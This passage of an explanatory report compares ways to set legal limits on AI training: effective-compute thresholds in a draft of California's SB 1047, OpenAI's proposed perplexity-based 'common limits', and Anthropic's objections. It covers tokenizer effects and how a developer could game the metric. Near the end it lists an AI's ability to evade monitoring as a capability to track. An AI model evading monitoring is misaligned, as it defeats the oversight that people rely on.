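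California came close to adopting a threshold in effective compute. A May 2024 draft of SB 1047, which Pistillo and Villalobos quote, covered any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. In principle, such a threshold would never become outdated.

A developer would have struggled to know whether its model met the threshold. If efficiency improved sixfold a year, the equivalent of 10^26 operations after two years would be 10^26 ÷ 36, or 2.8 × 10^24. Across Ho and colleagues' full range, it could be anywhere from 4 × 10^22 to 10^26. The drafters proposed to determine equivalence with common benchmarks, which a developer can run only once it has a model. The final bill went back to an operation count and a cost. Heim and Koessler had judged effective compute a better proxy for risk than raw compute but much harder to measure.

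### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a shared metric for safety standards. To calculate it, a developer runs the model over text it has not seen and records the probability, p, that the model gave to each token that actually came next. The average of −ln(p) is the log-perplexity, also called loss. At a log-perplexity of 0.7, the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time, because e^0.7 ≈ 2.

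Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's test text, though he doesn't know which abilities. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central idea, which is that developers would agree on "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross one until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. A week later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

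The main advantage of a perplexity threshold over a FLOP count is that it accounts for better pre-training methods. If a developer halves the compute it needs for a given model, the model's perplexity doesn't change and it stays on the same side of the threshold. Perplexity data also revealed a change that might otherwise have stayed private. OpenAI published results for 13 models, and Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. Going from GPT-4.5's 0.876 to 0.70 would take eight years at the old pace and just over one at the new.

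In Anthropic's response on 4 December, Kaplan published the company's own curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but he saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. According to oaoage's summary, loss does not reflect gains from reinforcement learning, developers can change the measured loss through their choice of training set-up and test format, and a cap would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

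OpenAI's history supports the first objection. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that perplexity differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. A limit just below GPT-4's score would have permitted nearly everything OpenAI released in that time.

Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that, among open-weight reasoning models with equal perplexity, capability still rose about half as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier, with a range of 35% to 75%. If the same holds for the leading companies, a perplexity cap could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure that it does, especially once a cap has made post-training the main way to improve.

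The second objection is partly a matter of arithmetic. Companies cut text into tokens differently, and Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Imagine a passage that one company splits into 1,000 tokens, with a log-perplexity of 0.90 and thus a total of 900. If another company's model predicts the passage exactly as well but splits it into 1,300 tokens, its log-perplexity is

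900 ÷ 1,300 ≈ 0.69

The second model would appear to fall inside Pachocki's window, and the first far outside it. OpenAI employees replied that this isn't hard to adjust for, and that dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would make most of the correction. Deliberate manipulation is harder to rule out. Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, thought a developer could easily worsen a model's perplexity while barely harming the abilities the developer cares about. Davidmanheim agreed that sabotaging the result on a known text would be trivial, but he considered most other measures easier to game.

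Perplexity is also hard to use in a licensing law because chip records can't reveal it. An outside inspector would need access to the model and to test text that the developer had never seen. The developer can forecast perplexity from smaller runs but can measure the final value only after pre-training. Kaplan would track several things together, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The first two also require a finished model to test, and the third describes a whole company. An official deciding whether a planned run needs a permit would therefore have only forecasts of all three.
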